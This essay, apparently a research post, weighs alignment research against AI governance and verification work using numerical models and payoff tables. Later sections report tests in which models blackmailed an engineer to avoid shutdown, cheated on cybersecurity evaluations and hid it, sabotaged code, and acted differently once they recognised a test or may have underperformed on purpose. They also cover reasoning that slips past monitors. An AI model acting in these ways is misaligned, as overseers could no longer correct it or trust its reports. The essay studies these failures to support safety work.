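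Three years is at the short end for *T*. In the scenario by AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and China did nothing to stop it. Others expect more time. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026), 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AI that could do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. If *T* were six and a half years, the break-even delay would rise from 1.1 days to 2.4, making each governance researcher harder to justify.

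### Returns when nobody knows the difficulty

The simple model treats a ten-year delay as ten times as good as a one-year delay. That can't be right when researchers have only three years to begin with, since their chance of success can't rise above 100%. The model needs a way to turn work into a probability of success.

Owen Cotton-Barratt supplies one in Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He imagines that a problem stays unsolved until the total work reaches some threshold, and that nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough approximation, the threshold is then equally likely to fall within any doubling of the work, between the lowest plausible amount *x* and the highest, *y*. The chance that an amount *z* is enough is

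ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Each doubling of total work adds the same chance of success, so each year of one person's work adds less as the total grows. If people have already done some work without success, that amount becomes the new *x*.

If the technical safety field grew steadily by 21% a year to its 2025 size, its members will have done roughly 4,000 person-years of work by the end of 2026. We use two landmarks from the difficulty scale as values of *y*: 30,000 person-years for steam engine safety and 3.5 million for Apollo. We assume that alignment is possible and that all of the field's work counts towards it.

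| Work from now on | Chance of success if steam engine safety is the upper limit | Chance of success if Apollo is the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers for 3 years | 28% | 8% |
| 1,200 researchers for 3 years | 32% | 9% |
| 1,000 researchers for 4 years | 34% | 10% |
| 1,000 researchers for 13 years | 72% | 21% |

To do as much good as 200 more alignment researchers, 200 governance researchers would now have to raise the chance of a one-year delay by 62 percentage points, or of a ten-year delay by 9 points (up from 6 in the simple model). These figures are the same in both columns because changing the upper limit changes the value of people and of time in the same proportion. Cotton-Barratt handles problems that may be impossible by multiplying the chance of success by the chance that the problem is solvable, which has a similar effect.

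In this scenario, how hard alignment is may matter less to the choice than people think, unless researchers have a good idea of how much work is left. If they knew they would fall 600 person-years short, 200 extra researchers would be enough, and even a guaranteed century of delay could do no better.

The logarithmic rule also doesn't fit every kind of work. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) gives the example of paying people to haul rubbish out of a yard, where twice the money removes about twice as much. Fitting monitoring equipment to thousands of data centres would be more like hauling rubbish, although inventing the equipment is a research problem.

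It is harder to say what alignment researchers would do with the delay. If they worked at half speed, perhaps because a treaty barred them from training newer models to study, 200 governance researchers would need to raise the chance of a ten-year delay by 15 percentage points. Even making a one-year delay certain wouldn't be enough. The AI Futures Project's plan looks better in this respect than a long halt, unless its critics are right that expert-level AI wouldn't help much with alignment.

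Better estimates of how the chance of success changes with extra years would be more useful than any refinement of this model. An *AI 2040* co-author said that the team was trying to survey respected thinkers on this question, and expected substantial gains from having years or decades more. The team doesn't seem to have published any results.

### The next verification researcher

There are about 50 verification researchers, and the next one may do more or less good than the current average.

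Suppose, again with invented numbers, that verification needs at most 10,000 person-years of research, that researchers have done 150 so far, and that the 50 now working on it will do another 150 in the next three years. By Cotton-Barratt's formula, those three years raise the chance that the tools work by about 16 points. One further person-year on verification adds 0.08 points, compared with 0.007 points for one on alignment, even using the lower of the two limits. The alignment figure is smaller because so many more people have already worked on alignment.

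Verification research has less of an advantage once politics is taken into account. Working verification tools gain time only if governments also want an agreement, which has some probability *w*. Suppose an agreement would bring a ten-year delay, raising the chance of solving alignment by 44 percentage points, as in the table. Then the 50 people now working on verification do as much good as 50 alignment researchers if *w* is about 15%. For the next verification researcher to match the next alignment researcher, *w* must be about 20%, because each addition to the field contributes less than the last. If *w* is only 5%, the next alignment researcher does about four times as much good as the next verification researcher.

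*AI 2040* gives its own plan a 3–15% chance of happening, which suggests that one more researcher would do more in alignment than in verification. But if verification needs at most 1,000 person-years, the break-even value of *w* falls to about 9%, which is within that range. A lower value of *a* would also favor verification. The case for verification is weaker if an agreement might collapse early, or if governments could halt training with cruder methods, because the tools would then add less. Alignment research probably does more per person in this scenario, but these guesses don't support a gap of ten or a hundred times.

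They also treat *w* as fixed. Harack and colleagues expect research and development now to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk, which would change what is politically possible. People at the Berkeley workshop disagreed about how much difference this would make. Some pointed out that people who think the race is reckless but keep racing usually use fear of a rival as their excuse. Others thought that governments were racing because they expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, and that better inspections wouldn't change that.

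### The argument over buying time

Alignment researchers had a version of this argument in 2022, when Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. The three had been encouraging nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment, but had changed their minds. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were working on buying time and recommended raising that to 40–60%. Thomas Larsen later co-wrote *AI 2040*.

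They gave four reasons. A year's delay gives the whole field another year. Time gained just before dangerous AI arrives is worth more than time gained now, because there will be more researchers then, with better knowledge and AI assistants. Many people are better suited to buying time than to alignment research. Buying time may also have other benefits, such as more cooperation between companies.

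The field's growth of 21% a year supports the argument that extra time is worth more if it comes later. At that rate the field would be 77% larger after three years, so a year added then would contain 77% more human work than a year now. Larsen and colleagues thought AI assistants might make such a year five to ten times as valuable.

Their rough calculation was that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of alignment research, adjusted for quality. This is a bold estimate. The technical field had about 300 people in 2022, so raising the share who worked on buying time from 20% to 50% would have added about 90 people. For the estimate to hold, each year of their work would have had to delay AI by five to eighteen months. If an hour gained near the end is worth five to ten ordinary hours, the delay needed falls to between about two weeks and four months. That is easier to imagine,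 but still a lot for 90 people to achieve every year.

They also had different work in mind, such as meetings with staff at AI companies, tests that reveal when a model is dangerous, and papers that turn theoretical worries into experiments. These work mainly by changing what developers believe, whereas verification tools are for people who already want a limit but don't trust one another to keep it.

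Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, wrote the longest reply. He thought some ways of buying time were among the best things he could do himself, but expected the world to get a lot worse if many more people followed the advice. A community organised around persuading others would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, and would become worse at thinking about the problem. Telling people how powerful AI will be also makes some of them want to build it. Habryka thought that safety-minded people who joined AI companies to gain influence had mostly helped the companies build AI faster.

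In the model, this means *D* can be negative. Larsen and colleagues accepted that both kinds of work can do harm. Larsen thought the best argument against buying time was that slowing the more careful companies could let a less careful one overtake them.

Verification research avoids some of these problems. An engineer measuring a server's power use has little reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, and a limit that inspectors can check is meant to slow everyone at once. But if governments trust verification tools that don't work, they may relax while a rival trains AI models in secret.

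Another objection is that if 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, slowing AI by a given percentage might take 100 times as many people as speeding up alignment by the same percentage. That comparison would be fair if people slowed AI by persuading researchers to quit one at a time, but a law or treaty applies to all 30,000 at once. Any small group is very unlikely to get one adopted, but the difficulty doesn't rise in proportion to the number of people the law or treaty covers.

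Since then the field has moved some way in the direction Larsen and colleagues wanted. Non-technical staff made up about a quarter of AI safety workers in 2022 and about 45% in 2025. The leaders surveyed in February 2026 most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy when asked which of 14 areas most needed significantly more resources. Technical safety research came tenth, chosen by 15%.

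This is useful evidence about where insiders see a shortage, though the question didn't cover verification or the good done per person. The sample is also narrow. One critic said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular set of ideas, shown them memos arguing for those ideas, and then reported that leaders agreed. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for many of the memos and that some had probably answered before reading them.

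Cotton-Barratt (2015) also argues, in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, that people should prefer to work on risks early, other things being equal, because nobody knows when a risk will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. This is compatible with the case for late time, which concerns a year of delay at the end rather than a year of work now. Hardware that takes five years to design and install has to be started long before governments want to use it to gain time.

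### When AI does the research

AI systems that can do alignment research would change both sides of the comparison. Suppose they do as much work as 10,000 people and work alongside the 1,000 human researchers. If all of them work perfectly in parallel, one day of delay allows 11,000 person-days of research, about what one person could do in 30 years. If *a* is 0.5, that day is worth only about 3.3 of today's days. Experiments still take time and chips, and people can check only a limited amount of work.

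People disagree about whether AI can do this safely. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sets a first goal of building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could align a superintelligence could also align a weaker system. It may be much easier. AI capable enough to escape human control would probably also be capable enough to do the research, so there should be a period when developers could use it.

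A lot depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a decent record of judging. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual work, such as arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, where there may be no experiment to run and experts already disagree about which human work is good. An AI might produce work that is convincing but wrong. If it has goals of its own, it might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith hopes that automated experimental work will come first and produce better ways to check the conceptual work.

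He also lists more mundane ways to fail. There are few examples of good alignment research to train on, companies may not put in the effort to make AI good at it, and there may be too little time to use the AI once it works. Carlsmith therefore still considers restraint in developing more capable AI extremely important. Attendees at the February summit also disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

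If it does work, human alignment researchers may still be worth a lot in the meantime. Someone who finds a better way to check an AI's arguments could improve the output of all 10,000 simulated colleagues. One more routine experiment adds less, because AI will soon run such experiments cheaply, so the case for moving from alignment to governance is stronger for people who do routine work.

AI could speed up verification research too. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. Under the plan, AI would design better security hardware, improve verification algorithms and help look for secret projects. Much of this work is easy to check, because one team can build a device and another can try to break it. That may make it easier to automate than conceptual alignment research.

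More intelligence would help with the practical work of verification, though much of the delay comes from manufacturing, testing and getting permission. AI can propose a chip design in an afternoon, but chipmakers would still need years to produce it and replace the chips already in use. Someone also has to install monitoring devices in working data centres and find out what goes wrong. Small demonstrations can use ordinary components, according to Cankaya, but the hard problems include moving secrets into a secure facility and keeping people from physically reaching the sensitive equipment.

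Diplomacy may be even slower. Amodo offers the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured explosions there, which gave each side direct experience of the other's methods. Even if software had produced a perfect measuring method, each government would still have wanted its own people to try it. For AI, even the initial contacts are missing. The Berkeley group found almost no one in mainland China working on verification for a treaty.

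This affects what verification researchers should do now. If AI will soon be good at designing protocols, a person who spends three years on a slightly better protocol may have wasted much of that time. Running a trial in a real data centre, or getting American and Chinese engineers to agree on a fair test, is harder to postpone. The prospect of AI help also strengthens the argument for early work, since AI could shorten the time before dangerous systems exist far more than it shortens a hardware trial.

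### Fit, and what each needs from the other

The model assumes that all alignment researchers are equally good. Larsen and colleagues think the best researchers may be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as a typical one. If 10 of the 1,000 are each worth 100 ordinary researchers, an ordinary recruit adds only half as much to total progress as the model implies, or as much as about half a day of delay would. Another researcher as good as one of those ten would be worth 55 days of delay.

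People near the top should therefore nearly always stay in alignment, while other work has to achieve much less to be the better choice for an ordinary researcher. But it is hard to know which you are. Larsen and colleagues think it is fairly easy to tell who is in the top 10–20% of junior researchers, but extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% will turn out to be exceptional. They also assume that ability matters less for buying time. Habryka disagreed, and expected most people who tried it to do harm. In verification, his view seems right about people who negotiate with governments, but less so about people who build network taps, because other engineers can find their mistakes.

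Many of the people needed for verification would never have worked on alignment. Cankaya's list includes specialists in data-centre networks, optical chips and high-frequency trading hardware, along with arms control veterans and diplomats. Hiring an optical engineer from a telecoms company takes no researchers away from alignment, though it may take some funding. Comparing the value of one more researcher in each field matters most for people who could do either job, such as machine learning engineers and security researchers, and for funders deciding which job to pay for.

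Governance research and alignment research are each worth more when the other is also being done. A year of delay adds 1,000 person-years of alignment research if there are 1,000 alignment researchers, and nothing if there are none. Both MIRI's treaty and the AI Futures Project's plan rely on alignment research to show when it is safe to go further.

Some of the tools also depend on trustworthy AI. If an AI system that checks a developer's secret work has its own reasons to lie, its reports can't be trusted, so progress in alignment would directly improve verification. Verification can also help alignment. For example, Amodo wants developers to be able to prove that the model doing their internal AI research is the same one that passed safety tests.

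## Dividing effort when the difficulty is unknown

A funder has to divide its money before anyone knows whether alignment is easy, hard or impossible. The table below gives invented payoffs for one more unit of effort, such as another million dollars. The percentages are how likely the funder thinks each scenario is. "Impossible" means impossible either in principle or in the time available.

| Extra effort goes to | Easy (30%) | Intermediate (50%) | Impossible (20%) | Average | Worst case | Maximum regret |
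|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5.3 | 0 | 4 |
| Governance research | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Half of each | 2 | 8.5 | 2 | 5.25 | 2 | 2 |

The zero for alignment research is slightly too low, since researchers who find failures can help persuade governments to stop. Governance research gets only 4 in the impossible scenario because governments may never agree to stop.

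Alignment research has a higher average than governance research, but the gap is too small to mean much. The averages would be equal if governance research were worth 7.2 instead of 7 in the intermediate scenario. Governance research has a better worst case and a smaller maximum regret than alignment research, but an even split has the smallest maximum regret of the three options.

Governance research does better in both the easy and the impossible scenarios, so the comparison depends mostly on how likely the intermediate scenario is. If the probabilities of the other two stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, the two averages are equal when the intermediate scenario has a probability of about 48%.

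Real disagreements are much wider than that. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* sketches four typical views of how hard the problem is. The table below uses the same payoffs, with invented credences for each view.

| View | Easy / intermediate / impossible | Alignment average | Governance average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably easy, with some chance of extreme difficulty (many AI companies) | 60 / 20 / 20 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
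| Spread out, with more weight in the middle (many safety organisations) | 20 / 60 / 20 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Probably extremely hard or impossible (many supporters of a pause) | 10 / 20 / 70 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Either easy or extremely hard (some alignment researchers) | 40 / 20 / 40 | 2.4 | 4.2 |

AI companies and supporters of a pause disagree about almost everything here, but both have reason to support governance research. The companies would want customer checks and secure model weights, while supporters of a pause would want ways to find hidden chips.

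These results assume that governance research does some good if alignment is easy. If it instead does harm because governments use the tools to impose needless limits, and its payoff in the easy scenario is −1, its average falls to 4.0 and its worst case becomes worse than that of alignment research. Alignment research then has the higher average as long as the intermediate scenario has a probability above about 12%.

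Governance research would still have the smaller maximum regret, at 3 compared with 4, because its regret in the easy scenario is 2, less than its regret of 3 in the intermediate one. Its payoff in the easy scenario would have to fall below −3 to change the comparison. Anyone who fears that governments will abuse the tools therefore has reason to be wary of choosing by maximum regret, because quite a lot of harm can leave the choice unchanged.

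### Where choices change the outcome most

One argument for concentrating effort is that people should focus on "affectable worlds", the scenarios where their choices make the most difference. The value of working on a scenario is its probability, times the value of success in it, times how easily people can achieve that success.

If alignment happens by itself, or if commercial pressure and ordinary care are enough, special effort to prevent misalignment adds little. If alignment is intractable, only restricting AI development will help, and that requires rivals to cooperate on a scale they may never achieve. Between these extremes, special effort is necessary and has a good chance of succeeding. Someone might therefore devote most of their effort to this middle case even if they think it is less than 50% likely.

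The argument depends on payoffs outside the intermediate scenario being small. In the first table, that is true of alignment research, which gets 5 of its average of 5.3 from the intermediate scenario, but not of governance research, which gets only 3.5 of its 5.2 there. Planning as if the intermediate scenario were certain would therefore ignore about a third of governance research's value but only 6% of alignment research's. It would also count affectability twice, because the payoffs already reflect how much people can change in each scenario.

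Someone could still defend lower payoffs for governance research. The argument is about misalignment, and if misuse is left out, governance research may be worth nothing in the easy scenario. Someone who thinks states will almost certainly never agree to a halt might also reduce its payoff in the impossible scenario from 4 to 1. With both changes, its average would be 3.7, well below the 5.3 for alignment research. But leaving out misuse is hard to justify for a funder that cares about all the harm AI could do, and any estimate of the chance of a halt is a political guess.

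Liability rules, transparency requirements and better-designed institutions may also make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, so focusing on worlds where effort can change the outcome doesn't have to mean focusing on alignment research. However, policies meant for the impossible scenario could backfire in the intermediate one. For example, a long ban on training new models might stop researchers from testing methods that would have worked. If so, governance research aimed at a halt should have a payoff lower than 7 in the intermediate scenario, while more flexible tools could keep theirs.

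In a related argument about policy, the LessWrong commenter Akash says that decisions that change the world's default course matter much more if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, the default course seems fine as far as alignment goes, though power might still become too concentrated. Akash therefore considers the hard cases worth thinking about even if the risk of misalignment is fairly low, and adds that the most valuable ones to think about may be somewhat hard but not intractable.

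Akash assumes that policy is worth little in the easy scenario and a lot in the others. That supports designing policy for the hard cases, but it doesn't support preferring policy to alignment research, which is also worth most when alignment is fairly hard. If governance research were worth 0 in the easy scenario and the other payoffs stayed the same, its average would be 4.3. To match alignment research, it would have to be worth 9 in either the intermediate or the impossible scenario. In the intermediate scenario, where alignment research does best, a payoff of 9 would make governance research nearly as good as alignment research. Someone who expected the tools to bring a long, well-used delay could believe that, but governments seem unlikely to want such a delay.

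### Evidence about the difficulty

Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. He also thinks models pick up an understanding of human values from their training text. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

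If they are right, the easy scenario deserves more weight, and the payoffs in the first table would favour governance research. But an AI system could understand human values without acting on them, and progress may not stay smooth once AI systems do most of the research.

Anthropic has some of the best evidence that alignment research can fix a specific problem. In tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of older Claude models. Their tests tempted a model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

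They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which cut the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. They got the same improvement from conversations in which an AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. This took only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the larger set, and the resulting model also did better in a broader test of its behaviour.

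In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning.

One would hope to see results like these if enough research can solve alignment. If they moved ten percentage points of credence from the impossible scenario to the intermediate one, alignment research would lead by 6.3 to 5.5. But the shift should probably be smaller. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligence is still unsolved, and that nobody knows whether their methods will keep working on more capable models. They also don't think the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed training tasks.

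Their results also show that training a model on a test can remove little more than a sign of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained directly on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the broader methods.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was more pessimistic. He wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could have identical alignment training and still adopt different values, depending on documents they had learned from earlier. This is partly good news, because they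 used it to reduce misbehaviour, but it also means that a developer can't infer a model's values from its alignment training alone.

Poor generalization makes the easy scenario less likely. How this should change the division of effort depends on whether researchers can fix the problem. If ten percentage points move from the easy scenario to the intermediate one, alignment research scores 6.2 and governance research 5.6. If they move to the impossible scenario, governance research scores 5.3 and alignment research 5.2. *Teaching Claude Why* gives some reason to favour the shift to the intermediate scenario, since better training data improved generalization.

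Lindsey's team has also shifted effort from a long-term attempt to understand neural networks completely towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. The team says it needs to investigate current misbehaviour, and it doesn't present the change as an admission that the older approach failed. But Anthropic had considered mechanistic interpretability the most promising approach to the harder intermediate cases. With less long-term work on it, those cases become harder to solve in time, unless others take it up.

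Current models still misbehave in tests. The UK's AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When asked, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends more on how developers trained a model, which suggests developers can reduce it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports more failures in experiments with leading models, some of which sabotaged code or assisted fraud.

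These failures are evidence against the most optimistic view, that alignment takes almost no effort. They also make alignment research more productive, because researchers can study and fix them.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. In *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Maxwell (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. He considers the risk from current models low.

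The 10% figure alone hardly helps to divide effort between the fields. One person could reach it by giving the impossible scenario a 20% chance and expecting a fatal superintelligence within the decade in half of those cases. Another could rule out the impossible scenario, give the intermediate one an 80% chance, and expect developers to fail fatally in one of eight such cases. If the first person gave the other two scenarios 30% and 50%, the two fields would be almost equal. The second person would favour alignment research by 8.2 to 6.2.

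Hubinger's estimate is a better argument for spending more on both fields than for any particular split between them. His remark about the lack of a plan is more useful for dividing the money, because it suggests that modest extensions of existing methods are less likely to be enough. It is still one expert's judgment, and Dalrymple's is much more hopeful.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

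The most capable models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model was sure, or that it behaved differently as a result. A model that was equally suspicious in ordinary use might behave equally well there. The danger is a model that behaves well only during tests, which Anthropic warned about in 2023.

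Anthropic has seen some models behave differently when they recognised a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company also said models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model might do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, so that developers release it or watch it less closely. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but admits that its methods for measuring whether models recognise them are imperfect.

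Reading a model's written reasoning is one way to catch it pretending, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let developers monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said it is getting harder to determine exactly how capable the most advanced models are.

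AISI's findings make behavioural tests weaker evidence, but they don't make any one scenario much more likely. A funder who had moved money because models did well in such tests should move some of it back. The findings also strengthen the case for research on methods that don't depend on a model's cooperation, such as inspecting its internal activity.

A small calculation shows how misleading a good result can be. Start with credences of 30%, 50% and 20%, and suppose a model takes a demanding test. It has a 90% chance of passing if alignment is easy and 60% if alignment is intermediate. In the impossible scenario it also has a 90% chance, because there the model is good at recognising tests and hiding its aims. Multiplying each credence by the chance of the result, then dividing by the total, gives:

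| | Easy | Intermediate | Impossible | Alignment average | Governance average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 30% | 50% | 20% | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| If the model passes | 36% | 40% | 24% | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| If the model fails | 12% | 80% | 8% | 8.1 | 6.3 |

A pass makes the impossible scenario more likely, because it mainly lowers the probability of the scenario in which researchers would have seen a problem. It also moves effort towards governance research, while a visible failure moves effort towards alignment research. These probabilities are invented, and the result depends on the model being able to hide the problem. If the model had only a 60% chance of passing in the impossible scenario, a pass would slightly lower the probability of that scenario, from 20% to about 17%.

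Most current models may be unable to hide their aims that well, but their good behaviour would be weak evidence anyway, because people can still check most of what they do. If today's models would mostly behave well in all three scenarios, their good behaviour is no reason to change the credences.

*How difficult is AI Alignment?* describes how failures might change as alignment gets harder. At the easier levels, a model pursues a crude version of its goal and makes little effort to hide it. At a harder level, it might answer accurately whenever people can check, but give a convenient wrong answer about an economic policy because nobody will know for years. At still harder levels, it might behave well throughout its tests to serve a long-term goal, or sabotage its own performance to stop training from changing that goal.

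At the hardest levels, methods that work on weaker systems stop working on stronger ones, so years of successful experiments could be what the article calls "illusory progress". The experiments would still show that researchers can align the systems they tested, and that could be enough if those systems can help with the next step. But the experiments can't rule out a sudden change later.

### The case for a mixed portfolio

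An even split does well in the first table because it is never very far from the best choice. A split of 43% for alignment and 57% for governance does slightly better, with a maximum regret of 1.7. But a funder that cares only about the average would give everything to alignment research, however small its lead, as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

In practice, payoffs fall as a field gets more money, because the best projects get funded first. Suppose the benefit from each field grows with the square root of the new money it receives. If *A* and *G* are the average payoffs of alignment and governance research, the best split of the new money is *A*² to *G*². With averages of 5.3 and 5.2, alignment research should get 51% of the money. Even if alignment research had twice the average payoff, governance research should still get 20%.

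This reasoning applies to a large funder or to the whole field. One small grant hardly changes the payoffs, so a small donor can support whichever project is better. A researcher will usually do more good by specializing than by dividing their time. Both should consider what others are already doing. With around 1,000 people in technical safety and barely 50 in verification, an even split of new money would still leave most of the field working on alignment.

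Some of the money should go to finding out how hard alignment is. If the funder could learn which scenario was true before choosing, its average payoff would rise from 5.3 to 6.7. The imperfect test described above would raise it to about 5.7, since the funder could choose governance research after a pass and alignment research after a failure. That is a quarter of the possible gain, even though the test can't distinguish the easy scenario from the impossible one.

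Research of this kind would involve finding predictions on which optimists and pessimists disagree, then testing them on systems that people can still control. For example, researchers can try to produce misalignment in small models to see how easily it arises and whether methods that remove it from one model also work on a more capable one. A funder would learn more from a problem that keeps coming back after several different fixes than from another high score on a familiar test.

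The portfolio can change as such evidence arrives, though some parts can change faster than others. A machine learning engineer may be able to move between fields in months, whereas hardware trials take years. A funder that is nearly undecided can start the hardware trials now and keep more of its later spending flexible. If methods like those in *Teaching Claude Why* keep working on new models and in unfamiliar situations, alignment research should get more of that later money, until the remaining problems look easy enough that misuse becomes the greater concern. If each new generation of models needs a new fix for the same fault, and researchers understand the fault no better, more should go to governance research.
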